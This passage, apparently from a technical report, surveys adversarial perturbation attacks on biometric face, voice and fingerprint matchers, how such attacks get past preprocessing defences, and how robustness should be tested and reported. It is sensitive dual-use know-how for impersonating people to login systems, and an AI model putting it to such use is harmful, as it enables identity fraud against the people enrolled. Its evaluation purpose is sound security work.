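The attacker compresses or rounds a copy of the current image, computes the ordinary gradient at that copy, and applies the step to the current image. The gradient is slightly wrong each time, so the attack may need more steps.

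For a random step, the attacker averages over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

∇ₓ E[s(t(x), r)] ≈ (1/N) · (∇ₓ s(t₁(x), r) + … + ∇ₓ s(t_N(x), r))

Suppose the randomness adds Gaussian noise to each gradient value, with a standard deviation three times that value's magnitude. A single draw gives the right sign for 63% of the pixels, which is not much better than guessing. The average of 30 draws gives the right sign for about 97%.

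Randomness at login is also weak against repeated attempts. If the matcher accepts an altered photograph on 30% of its random draws, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. A test that submits each photograph once would measure a success rate of only 30%.

### Preprocessing in front of a face matcher

Mahmoudifar tried four kinds of preprocessing on the 400 pairs from the attack experiments. The undefended matcher had decided all 400 pairs correctly. The table shows the share of correct decisions at the largest budget, about 1.3 grey levels.

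| Preprocessing | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 99.5% | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 99.8% | 59.3% | 50.8% |
| 4-bit colour | 99.0% | 58.3% | 51.8% |

JPEG compression raised the number of correct decisions under PGD from 136 to 237 and lowered the number on unaltered pairs by only two. But the attack was not designed to account for the compression, so Mahmoudifar treats the gains as preliminary.

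Some of the gain may come from rounding rather than compression. A JPEG encoder works on whole grey levels, so FGSM's change of 1.28 levels would be rounded to 1 before compression began. Without a defence, the matcher was 53.0% accurate against an FGSM change of 1.02 levels, so rounding alone could account for about nine of the 22 points that JPEG gained under FGSM.

Yang and colleagues tested similar defences with several attacks, and their results show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The table gives the median smallest ℓ2 budget for impersonation, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value in grey levels. BIM is the basic iterative method, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches directly for the smallest change that crosses the threshold.

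| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2% to 99.7% | 0.53 to 1.17 | 0.41 to 0.73 | 0.39 to 0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.16 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colours | 99.6% | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 8.01 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 3.95 | 2.37 | 2.14 |

Random resizing and padding is twice as robust as PGD training when tested with FGSM, and it barely reduces accuracy. Its median drops to a quarter under the Carlini-Wagner attack, slightly below that of PGD training. JPEG compression seems to help under FGSM, but its Carlini-Wagner median of 0.67 is within the range of the undefended networks.

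Even 2.02 is probably too high for random resizing and padding. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the same defence to 0% accuracy on an image classifier, with perturbations of about eight grey levels.

The ℓ∞ results are another hint of noisy gradients. BIM beat the momentum method on all 15 undefended networks, but the momentum method did better against JPEG compression and random resizing. For evasion with random resizing, BIM needed a perturbation of 4.56 grey levels and the momentum method needed 4.25. Accumulating gradients averages out some of the randomness, so it acts as a crude form of EOT.

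### Adaptive attacks on voice defences

An attack can take the defence into account and still be weak. Joshi and colleagues placed a vocoder, a network that resynthesises speech from a compressed description, in front of a speaker identification network. They attacked the combined system twice, once with BPDA and once with the exact gradient through the vocoder.

| Iterative attack | No defence | Vocoder, approximate gradient | Vocoder, exact gradient |
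|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.001 | 2.3% | 99.7% | 36.4% |
| ε = 0.01 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.8% |

At the larger budget, the attack using the exact gradient reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. BPDA works when its approximation is close to the step it replaces. A vocoder can produce speech that sounds the same as its input but has a waveform that differs sample by sample, which may be why the approximation failed here.

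Adding random noise before the vocoder raised accuracy to 86.7% at ε = 0.01 under the exact-gradient attack. The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy of 93% for this combination, which matches the results with approximate gradients. The average with exact gradients is below 80%.

The 2026 paper *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* repeats the comparison for verification. The table shows equal error rates for one speaker matcher under a 50-step momentum attack. AudioPure adds noise and then removes it with a generative network. The last two defences use a trained network to choose the noise they add.

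| Defence | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | Attack includes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, simple version | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| Learned noise, two-step diffusion version | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The four defences score within three points of one another in the non-adaptive test. Under the adaptive attack, they differ by up to 44 points, and the simple version of learned noise does worse than guessing.

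Under the adaptive attack, random noise has four times the error rate of AudioPure. This is puzzling because the two defences do equally well in the non-adaptive test and leave almost equally distorted recordings, with signal-to-distortion ratios of 12.4 and 12.5 decibels. Noise also provides most of AudioPure's protection in the non-adaptive test, since omitting the denoising network hardly changes its error rate.

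One possible explanation is that the denoising network masks the gradient, in which case 10.40% is too optimistic. Another is that the attack on random noise was unrealistically strong. Once the experimenters removed the noise, the recordings it produced were harmless, and the error rate was 2.40%. This could happen if the attack had adapted to one particular draw of noise, which a real attacker couldn't predict. Attacking both defences with EOT and drawing fresh noise for the final test would help settle the question.

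### Checks on the attack

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of masked gradients, most of which apply directly to matchers. If any of these signs appear, the test needs repair before anyone relies on its result, though a defence that shows none of them can still be breakable.

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same budget. If FGSM does more, PGD is stuck or has a badly chosen step size. In the vocoder experiment of Joshi and colleagues, with approximate gradients and ε = 0.1, the network was 86.6% accurate under FGSM but 97.2% accurate under the iterative attack. That reversal was a reason to distrust the high figures, and attacks using the exact gradient confirmed that they were misleading.

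FGSM alone is a poor test of robustness. At ε = 0.01, Joshi and colleagues' undefended network was 92.3% accurate under FGSM but 0% accurate under the iterative attack.

An attack's success rate should approach 100% as the perturbation budget grows. A budget of 128 grey levels lets an attacker turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. For a given enrolled photograph, the matcher must either accept that grey picture, so that every impersonation succeeds, or reject it, so that every evasion succeeds. At 255 levels, an impersonator can submit the victim's own photograph. If the measured success rate levels off well below 100%, the attack is failing to find perturbations that exist.

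An attack's success rate should also never fall as its perturbation budget, ε, rises. FGSM fails this check on Joshi and colleagues' undefended network, where accuracy under attack rises from 90.0% at ε = 0.001 to 93.4% at ε = 0.1. The same fault made FGSM's success rate collapse at large budgets on the older i-vector voice matcher.

Giving an attack more steps and restarts should eventually stop raising its success rate. If the rate is still rising when the experiment ends, the reported accuracy partly reflects how long the attack ran. With random noise added before the vocoder, Joshi and colleagues' network was 96.9% accurate at ε = 0.01 in the main test. A 50-step attack, still using approximate gradients, reduced this to 70.5%.

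However, a plateau in the loss does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often levels off after a few steps at a loss well below what another attack can reach. Experimenters should therefore vary the step size as well as the number of steps.

Transfer attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker can also build a substitute model and submit the same image. If images computed on a substitute fool the matcher on pairs where PGD failed, the matcher's own gradients are misleading. A natural substitute is the same network without the defence. Random search provides a similar check. If 100,000 random perturbations within the budget include a successful one that PGD missed, PGD is not working properly.

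The last check is to try several losses, and here matchers differ from classifiers. FGSM and PGD take the same steps for the cosine and the squared distance, so reporting results for both tests only one attack. This is also true of any other increasing or decreasing function of the score, unless its gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

A loss is truly different only if it changes the direction of the gradient. For impersonation, the attacker could aim at the average embedding of several photographs of the victim, or try to match the output of an earlier layer of the network. For evasion, the attacker could move toward various other people instead of only away from the enrolled photograph. The experimenter still judges each attempt by the real score and threshold.

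Changing the attack algorithm can reveal as much as changing the loss. Among Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained face networks, the one with the SphereFace loss required the largest median perturbation for impersonation in ℓ∞ under BIM. In ℓ2, its median was also the highest under FGSM, at 6.79 grey levels, but the lowest under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at 1.93. The two norms are not directly comparable, but the wide gap between attacks in ℓ2 is a reason to test the network's apparent ℓ∞ advantage with a stronger attack than BIM.

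### AutoAttack, and fitting it to a matcher

The result of a hand-tuned attack depends heavily on the skill and patience of the experimenter, who often also designed the defence. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and adds some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then.

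This would stop the endless alternation in the earlier two-pixel example. But an attack that starts at (0, 0) would settle near (1/3, 1/3), with a loss of 0.33 instead of 3, so Auto-PGD still needs a random start.

The two versions use different losses. One is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The other, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

−(z_y − the largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

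where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest class scores. Dividing by a difference of scores means that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect, which removes the kind of masking described above.

The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced average accuracy to 54.8%, and Auto-PGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.5%.

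The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that reaches a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

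Several parts of AutoAttack have to change before it can be used on a matcher, because a matcher has no class scores. AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss needs at least three class scores, and the targeted version needs four. Restoring the classification layer from training would supply them, but the experiment would then test whether the network recognises people in its training set, which is a different task.

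Auto-PGD only needs a number to maximise, so the experimenter can give it s − τ for impersonation and τ − s for evasion. Nothing has to replace DLR's division, because the cosine already ignores the length of the embeddings. For FAB, the boundary between classes becomes the threshold. If the score were linear in the pixels, with gradient values g₁ to gₙ, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches it would be

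|τ − s| / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

and FAB would repeat this estimate as it moves. Square Attack can use the similarity score directly.

AutoAttack also aims at nine different wrong classes in turn, so it can still succeed if some attempts get stuck. In a biometric test, an evasion attack could aim at nine other people instead. An impersonation attack has only one victim, but it could aim at nine photographs of that person for similar variety, as long as the experimenter measures success against the enrolled photograph. Running both attacks at a fixed threshold gives separate bounds on false matches and false non-matches.

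### Automating the search for attacks

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice of four attacks with an automatic search for combinations of AutoAttack's components that succeed often in few steps. It tests them on models from RobustBench, which ranked more than 120 defences at the time. RobustBench gives the best known accuracy bound for each defence alongside the AutoAttack result, because another attack may reduce accuracy further.

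Such a search still chooses among known attacks. A new preprocessing step may require someone to read the defence's code, work out where the gradient breaks and write a replacement, as Athalye and colleagues did. AI agents can do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents can break published defences of image classifiers using the original research code. One agent broke 75% of the simplified defences, written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. Coding agents have improved greatly since those results from early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could automate now. To attack a matcher, an agent would also have to replace the classification loss and measure success at the matcher's threshold.

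## How a perturbed sample could reach a deployed system

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had a copy of the network, fed perturbed values straight into it and knew which enrolled sample the matcher would use. An outsider has to obtain each of these separately. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, lists the conditions for a false sample inserted behind the camera to succeed: it must replace the genuine sample, yield usable features, match the enrolled reference, get past the security procedures around the system and evade any attack detector. FGSM and PGD directly help an attacker meet only the matching condition.

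### What the attacker needs at each point

Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, names three main targets in a biometric system: the capture device, the data transmission and the data storage.

At the capture device, an attacker needs only something to show the camera or play to the microphone. But the sensor determines the final pixel or audio values, so the attacker can't set them exactly.

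To submit exact values, an attacker needs access to the transmission behind the sensor. According to ISO/IEC, this takes partial control over the device, so the risk is greatest on unsupervised computers and phones. For example, a customer who opens a bank account at home owns the camera and the device behind it, whereas a traveller at a staffed border gate controls neither.

A breach of the data storage can give the attacker the enrolled sample or its embedding, but a breach is not always necessary. ETSI (2025), the European telecommunications standards institute, sets rules for identity proofing, the check that people are who they claim to be before they receive, for example, a digital signature certificate. In the automated version, the matcher compares the applicant's face with the photograph in an identity document, so someone with a stolen passport already has the reference. For other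 systems, the attacker may have to use a different photograph of the victim. ISO/IEC rates faces and voices as easy to collect without contact, and iris images as difficult to collect when they require a special sensor and the victim's cooperation.

The attacker also needs the face-matching network or a good substitute. ETSI allows the applicant's own device to capture the image and run a first quality check, but the comparison and decision must take place in an environment that the provider controls, so the applicant's app doesn't need to contain the network. A phone that compares faces locally does contain one, though its hardware may make the weights hard to read.

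ETSI also requires the system to use a live video, take at least one image from it, and limit retries. A perturbation that works on one prepared photograph is not enough if the attacker can't predict which frame the matcher will use.

### Why processing weakens a perturbation

A perturbation depends on thousands of small changes that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose every pixel value has the same influence, and after some processing a share p of the changes still helps the attacker while the rest now does harm. The remaining effect is

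(2p − 1) × the original effect

If 90% of the changes still help, the attack keeps 80% of its effect. It keeps half at 75% and none at 50%.

Cropping weakens the attack by shifting the face within the image. Different detectors draw different boxes around a face, so after scaling, the eyes may be several pixels from where the attacker expected. The perturbation moves with the face, but face networks are trained on faces in a fixed position, so their gradients change when the face moves and the perturbation no longer has the same effect.

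When software shrinks a face image from 448 to 112 pixels across, it can average each block of 16 pixels into one. If those 16 pixels carry random changes of plus or minus eight grey levels, the average typically changes by only two. An attacker who includes the resizing in the gradient computation gives all 16 changes the same sign, so the average changes by the full eight levels.

JPEG compression represents each 8 × 8 pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. The rounding is usually coarser for finer patterns. If the software rounds to multiples of 40, a strength that the perturbation raises from 0 to 15 returns to 0, while one raised from 0 to 25 becomes 40. The attacker can shift the perturbation to coarser patterns, but this leaves fewer ways to influence the network.

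Recapture combines all these effects. A camera pointed at a print or a screen samples the picture on a new grid, from an angle the attacker can't fully control, and adds blur, colour changes and noise. The attacker can average gradients over many simulated captures, as they can against randomised defences, but the resulting perturbation has to work for all of them and is usually weaker on any single capture than one made for that capture alone.

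### One network, seven face detectors

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, measured the effect of cropping alone. They used the same ArcFace network for the attack and the matcher and changed only the face detector. They tested only evasion attacks, using 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities. The table shows the momentum iterative method's success rates for four of the seven detectors, with a budget of eight grey levels.

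| Detector used by the attacker | Matcher uses MTCNN | Matcher uses OpenCV | Matcher uses Dlib | Matcher uses CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| OpenCV | 93% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Dlib | 64% | 32% | 100% | 88% |
| CenterFace | 67% | 31% | 88% | 100% |

The largest drop in success rate, from 100% to 22%, occurred with another attack, LowKey, when the matcher used OpenCV and the attacker used CenterFace or MediaPipe. Using different detectors made little difference when they drew similar boxes. Attacks computed with MTCNN succeeded on at least 98% of photographs when the matcher used YOLO or RetinaFace.

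Part of the variation comes from the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each detector at an FMR of 5%. With the MTCNN attack in the first row, genuine pairs still scored 0.17 on average when the matcher used OpenCV and 0.30 when it used Dlib. Yet the attack succeeded more often against Dlib, so the Dlib threshold must be considerably higher. An FMR of 5% is very loose, and at a login system's stricter threshold, evasion would still work more often after a change of detector. The change would probably reduce the success of impersonation more, because the perturbed face has to match a particular person.

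In these tests, the matcher reused the box found on the unaltered photograph. A real system would run the detector on the perturbed photograph, where the box shifts slightly. When Croft and colleagues allowed for this, the old and new boxes shared about 93% of their combined area. The shift raised the average score between a photograph and its LowKey version from −0.58 to −0.30, even though the attacker knew both the network and the detector. Both scores are still low for two versions of the same photograph.

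The resizing method hardly mattered, with one exception that the paper does not discuss. When the momentum attack used nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies some pixels and ignores the rest, the perturbed photograph still scored 0.99 against the original on matchers that used other methods. The attack had probably changed only the copied pixels, and the averaging in the other methods then removed most of the effect. That explanation doesn't account for the score of 0.87 when the matcher also used nearest-neighbour resizing, which was still high.

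An attacker can recover much of the lost success rate by averaging the attack over several detectors and resizing methods. This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% when the attack started with MTCNN and the matcher used OpenCV. However, the averaged detectors came from the same software library as the tested ones, so the attacker may have trained on the detector that the matcher used.

The reported image quality is also too low for the stated budgets. Croft and colleagues give an average signal-to-noise ratio of 12.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 60 grey levels, while their largest budget was 12. Either the quality measure contains a scaling error or the attacks were far stronger than stated.

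### Through a loudspeaker

Sound reaches a microphone by several paths, which distorts the recording. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels about 2.1 centimetres between samples, so an echo whose path is 4.3 centimetres longer arrives about two samples late. For a tone of 4,000 hertz, that is half a cycle, and the echo partly cancels the direct sound. Loudspeakers and microphones also amplify some frequencies more than others.

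In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 630,000 attack recordings, totaling 800 hours, to measure how well attacks survive playback and re-recording. They used PGD for impersonation against four speaker matchers, with ε = 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. They then played the results through three loudspeakers, priced at about $50 to $300, and recorded them on three phones. In the last four rows of the table, the attacker computed the perturbation jointly on the three matchers other than the one being attacked.

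| Perturbation computed on | Matcher attacked | Success, direct input | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% |
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% |
| ECAPA | RawNet | 72.0% | 59.4% |
| the other three | RawNet | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| the other three | ECAPA | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| the other three | ResNet | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| the other three | XVector | 88.2% | 75.8% |

White-box attacks on ResNet and XVector also kept a 100% success rate after replay. Wang and colleagues attribute RawNet's different result to its input. RawNet learns its features from the raw sound wave, while the other three models start from a hand-designed summary of the frequencies, which replay distorts less than the raw wave.

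Much of the drop may occur because the attack stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold, so even a slight distortion can push the score back below it. After replay, perturbations computed on the other three networks fooled RawNet more than twice as often as those computed on RawNet itself. Since a white-box attacker could have used those perturbations too, 33.5% understates the risk.

An improved attack starts from a recording that a neural network has altered to sound replayed, and stops only when a simulated replay of the result also passes. These changes raised the white-box success rate on RawNet to 66.9%. For attacks transferred from the other three networks to ECAPA, the success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. Stopping later may by itself account for some of the gain.

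The conditions favoured the attacker. The recordings were made in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker, and the attack used the enrolled recording, which Wang and colleagues say attackers typically can't access. The matchers ran without a replay detector. The paper's own detector of adversarial recordings has an equal error rate of 11.2%, and it wrongly flags about 20% of genuine recordings taken from YouTube, so a voice login could not simply reject everything it flags.

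### Tests at the sensor

Presentation attack tests use physical or replayed fakes, such as masks, printed photographs and artificial fingers. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2017) covers only attacks at the sensor. Its two main measures are the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine (APCER) and the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks (BPCER). A laboratory can also test the whole system and count how many fakes match the victim.

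An artificial finger has to fool the liveness detector as well as the matcher, and the detector is often also a neural network with its own gradients. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint liveness competition that tested such detectors against adversarial perturbations for the first time. The organisers digitally altered existing sensor images of artificial fingers, so a real attacker would need both a fake finger and a way to alter the image after the sensor captures it.

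The organisers computed the attack on VGG19, a public image network, rather than on the competitors' models. They adapted VGG19 to fingerprints from an earlier competition and then ran Auto-PGD on it. The table gives the share of fakes accepted before and after the attack for four materials. The last column shows how often the third entry, Derm_C, could not extract features after the attack, which amounts to a rejection.

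| Material | jiiov | UNIFESP | Derm_C | Derm_C, no features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmer's glue | 18.6% → 32.7% | 28.2% → 6.1% | 1.1% → 0% | 88.0% |
| GLSpro | 58.7% → 71.9% | 29.7% → 3.4% | 51.7% → 0% | 33.1% |
| GSP400 | 49.2% → 78.6% | 16.8% → 1.5% | 31.3% → 0% | 33.6% |
| Prolastix | 30.6% → 78.1% | 26.8% → 1.2% | 23.9% → 0% | 35.3% |

The attack made jiiov more likely to accept the fakes but made the other two more likely to reject them. UNIFESP's low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because its features may have too little in common with VGG19's for the attack to transfer. Orrù and colleagues call their attacks relatively naive and expect stronger ones to do more damage. UNIFESP's complete system also rejected 99.7% of genuine comparisons, so it would be useless for logging in.

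Some details of the experiment are unclear. According to the paper, the organisers attacked only fakes that the detectors had rejected, yet jiiov accepted more than half of the GLSpro fakes before the attack. For one type of latex, all three entries have identical results before and after the attack, which suggests the altered images never reached the detectors.

### Tests behind the sensor

The European standard for injection attacks is CEN/TS 18099. Its 2026 edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN, 2026), excludes presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107 covers, and does not count injected samples that the system rejects for poor quality. Under the ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the 2024 edition, a laboratory testing for the "substantial" level tries at least ten kinds of false sample and two ways of inserting them over 25 working days. The "high" level requires at least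 15 kinds, three ways and 30 days. The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions to check that the system doesn't reject too many ordinary users.

The result is a pass or fail, not a success rate. If an attack works and the laboratory can repeat it, the evaluator awards points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access it required. An attack that scores 40 points or more counts as "high" and does not prevent a product from passing at the substantial level, but one that scores lower does.

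As a hypothetical example of how this scheme would rate a white-box attack, suppose an expert needs up to 25 days and closely guarded network weights to devise the attack, and a less skilled person can repeat it within a day. The total is 26, including four points for moderately difficult access to the product. Public weights would make the attack easier and lower the total to 20. Both totals are far below 40, so the product would fail at the substantial level even with secret weights.

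However, the laboratory does not have to try such an attack. A perturbed photograph fits the draft's definition of a modified biometric sample, but its examples are deepfakes, morphed and synthetic faces, artificial voices and the like. Neither the draft's requirements nor the published scopes of ISO/IEC 30107-3 and CEN/TS 18099 call for gradient-based attacks on the matcher.

ETSI requires providers to measure their matchers' false acceptance and false rejection against goals they set themselves, and mentions NIST's one-to-one face results as an example of best practice. Those results do not cover deliberate attacks. NIST also tests presentation attack detection and morph detection, but none of these tests appear to include perturbations computed from a matcher's gradients. A provider can therefore do well in all of them even if no one has run PGD on its matcher.

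### The European deadline at the end of 2026

ETSI requires accredited laboratories to test two parts of a remote identity check by the end of 2026. They must evaluate the presentation attack detector under ISO/IEC 19989-3, a standard for security evaluations. They must also test injection attack detection under CEN/TS 18099, at the substantial level for baseline identity proofing and the high level for extended proofing. Laboratories must repeat both tests at least every two years. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that the deadline still stood.

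The standard sets the deadline, rather than EU law directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes this version of the standard the reference for qualified trust service providers, companies that issue legally recognised certificates for uses such as electronic signatures. The regulation applies only from 19 August 2027, by which time a provider that follows the standard should already have both test reports. The European Commission's changes to the standard add requirements for error-rate targets and for laboratory tests of identity document checks, but none for adversarial perturbations.

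### Is the white-box attacker realistic?

Orrù and colleagues chose a black-box attack because the internals of deployed systems are usually secret. A further argument against white-box tests is that even an attacker who has the weights needs a way to insert the image, a good guess at the crop and a suitable reference. An attacker who can insert images may find it easier to use a deepfake or a stolen recording of the victim, neither of which requires a gradient. On this view, an operator with a limited budget should protect the camera and the connection first.

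The case for white-box tests is that attackers may obtain the network and operators can't easily replace it. An employee or supplier can copy the network file, or the vendor may have built its matcher on a public network. Replacing a leaked network is harder than changing a password because embeddings from the old network generally don't work with the new one. If the operator has kept only embeddings, every user has to enrol again.

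Attackers may not need a leak either, because perturbations can transfer between networks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with a single substitute ranged from 11% to 78%. Against ECAPA alone, the rate was 14% with RawNet as the substitute and 57% with XVector. The result of a black-box test therefore depends heavily on the tester's choice of substitute, and a real attacker may choose a better one.

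This last argument is the strongest reason to keep the white-box test, since nobody can list all the substitutes an attacker might use. But the practical risk also depends on the system. An 80% attack success rate on finished crops indicates a much greater risk for an app on the customer's own phone, where the attacker may be able to insert images, than for a staffed gate with its own camera.

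## What a credible robustness claim states

Nobody can check a claim such as "adversarial training made our face matcher 80% robust" because it doesn't specify whether the attacker was trying to evade recognition or impersonate someone. It also leaves out the match threshold, which may be one that no login system would use. The table lists what a claim has to specify, with made-up entries for a face matcher.

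| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Trait and test data | Faces; 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs of people absent from training |
| Attacker's goal | Evasion and impersonation, tested separately |
| Attacker's access | White-box, with the enrolled photograph; perturbs the finished crop of 112 × 112 pixels |
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, 8 grey levels out of 255 |
| Attack settings | PGD on the similarity score, 40 steps of 1 grey level, 10 random starts, best result kept |
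| Operating point | Clean FMR of 0.1% for both models, set on other people's photographs |
| Clean FNMR | 1% before training, 6% after |
| FMR under attack | 99% before training, 30% after |
| FNMR under attack | 99% before training, 45% after |

The attack settings let a reader judge whether the attack was strong enough for its failures to be evidence of robustness. The last two rows report errors on genuine and impostor pairs separately because an average can hide the more dangerous error, accepting an impostor. Under PGD at the largest budget, Mahmoudifar's matcher was 34.0% accurate overall, but 50.5% accurate on genuine pairs and only 17.5% on impostor pairs.

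### Comparing both models at the same false match rate

Adversarial training changes the scores of genuine and impostor pairs, so a threshold chosen for the old model gives different error rates on the new one. In a made-up example, impostor scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.23 gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. The attack can move any score by 0.25 in either direction.

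Suppose adversarial training lowers every score by 0.15, with or without an attack, and changes nothing else. The model would separate people exactly as well as before, and the attack would move scores just as far.

| | Before training | After, old threshold | After, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Clean FMR | 1% | below 0.01% | 1% |
| Clean FNMR | 0.7% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
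| FMR under attack | 57% | 9% | 57% |
| FNMR under attack | 22% | 59% | 22% |

With the old threshold, the retrained model seems to stop most impersonation attacks. The engineer could have got the same result without retraining by raising the old model's threshold to 0.38. When both models are set to the same clean FMR, the retrained model has no advantage.

Real adversarially trained networks can shift the other way. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* puts the usual threshold of open-source face matchers at around 0.2, but a TRADES network with the ArcFace loss accepted 16.6% of impostor pairs even at 0.785. At 0.2 it would probably accept almost anyone, so evasion would look nearly impossible, and a careless tester could report this as robustness.

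Yang and colleagues avoid this mistake by setting a separate threshold for each model. But they choose the threshold that maximises accuracy, which leaves the models at different FMRs. An undefended network with 99.6% accuracy makes 24 errors on the 6,000 LFW pairs, so its FMR can't exceed 0.8%. Four adversarially trained networks from their library have FMRs of 7.2% to 16.6% at their most accurate thresholds. This makes the trained networks look easier to impersonate, and harder to evade, than they would at the undefended networks' FMR.

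Matching the FMRs also reveals more of the false rejections that ordinary users would face. The library's PGD-trained network with the ArcFace loss accepts 84.2% of genuine pairs at its most accurate threshold, 0.357, but only 38.9% at 0.590, the threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1%.

To recalibrate, the experimenter scores the same unaltered impostor pairs with both models and picks, for each model, the threshold that accepts the chosen share of those pairs. The pairs should show people who appear in neither the training data nor the final test. Shapira and colleagues call calibration on clean data standard practice. Calibrating on attacked pairs would fix the FMR under attack in advance, so the test could no longer measure it. After recalibration, the experimenter also has to rerun any attack that stops on crossing the threshold.

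The evaluation needs enough impostor pairs to set the threshold reliably. Among the 3,000 standard LFW impostor pairs, an FMR of 0.1% means only three false matches, so the true FMR could plausibly lie between 0.02% and 0.3%.

Recalibration matters less when a defence hardly changes the scores. Mahmoudifar kept the threshold at 0.227 for all the preprocessing defences, and none of them moved the average genuine or impostor score by more than 0.01. However, the test included only pairs that the undefended matcher had classified correctly, so it can't establish the defended matchers' FMR on all pairs.

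### Converting attack success to a false match rate

Some attack success rates cover only pairs that the matcher decided correctly before the attack. To obtain the FMR under attack, the experimenter has to add the impostor pairs that the matcher accepted anyway:

FMR under attack = FMR + (1 − FMR) × attack success rate

Mahmoudifar's matcher had a clean FMR of 8.3%, and PGD succeeded on 82.5% of the correctly rejected impostor pairs that Mahmoudifar attacked. The FMR under attack is therefore

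0.083 + 0.917 × 0.825 ≈ 0.84

This assumes that pairs accepted before the attack stay accepted, which is reasonable for impersonation because the attacker can always submit the unaltered photograph. With the FNMR in the same formula, the 49.5% success rate on genuine pairs gives an FNMR under attack of about 54%.

Mahmoudifar's tables label the 82.5% "FAR adv", which makes it look like an FMR under attack. The difference between the success rate and the FMR under attack is small at the largest budget, but at the smallest, PGD's success rate of 11.5% corresponds to an FMR under attack of about 19%. For a matcher with a clean FMR of 0.01%, the difference is negligible.

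Excluding pairs the model got wrong before the attack can also make training look more effective than it was. Suppose two models have the same clean FMR and each compares the same 1,000 genuine pairs. The old model accepts 990 before the attack, and the attack makes it reject 495 of those, a success rate of 50%. The trained model accepts only 900, and the attack flips 405, a success rate of 45%. Both models reject 505 of the 1,000 pairs under attack, so the lower success rate comes only from the trained model's extra rejections before the attack.

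### How many attacks are enough

A success rate p measured on n independent pairs has a 95% margin of error of about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 82.5% on 200 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n.

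| Independent attacks, no success | Supported claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 200 | success rate below 1.5% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% |

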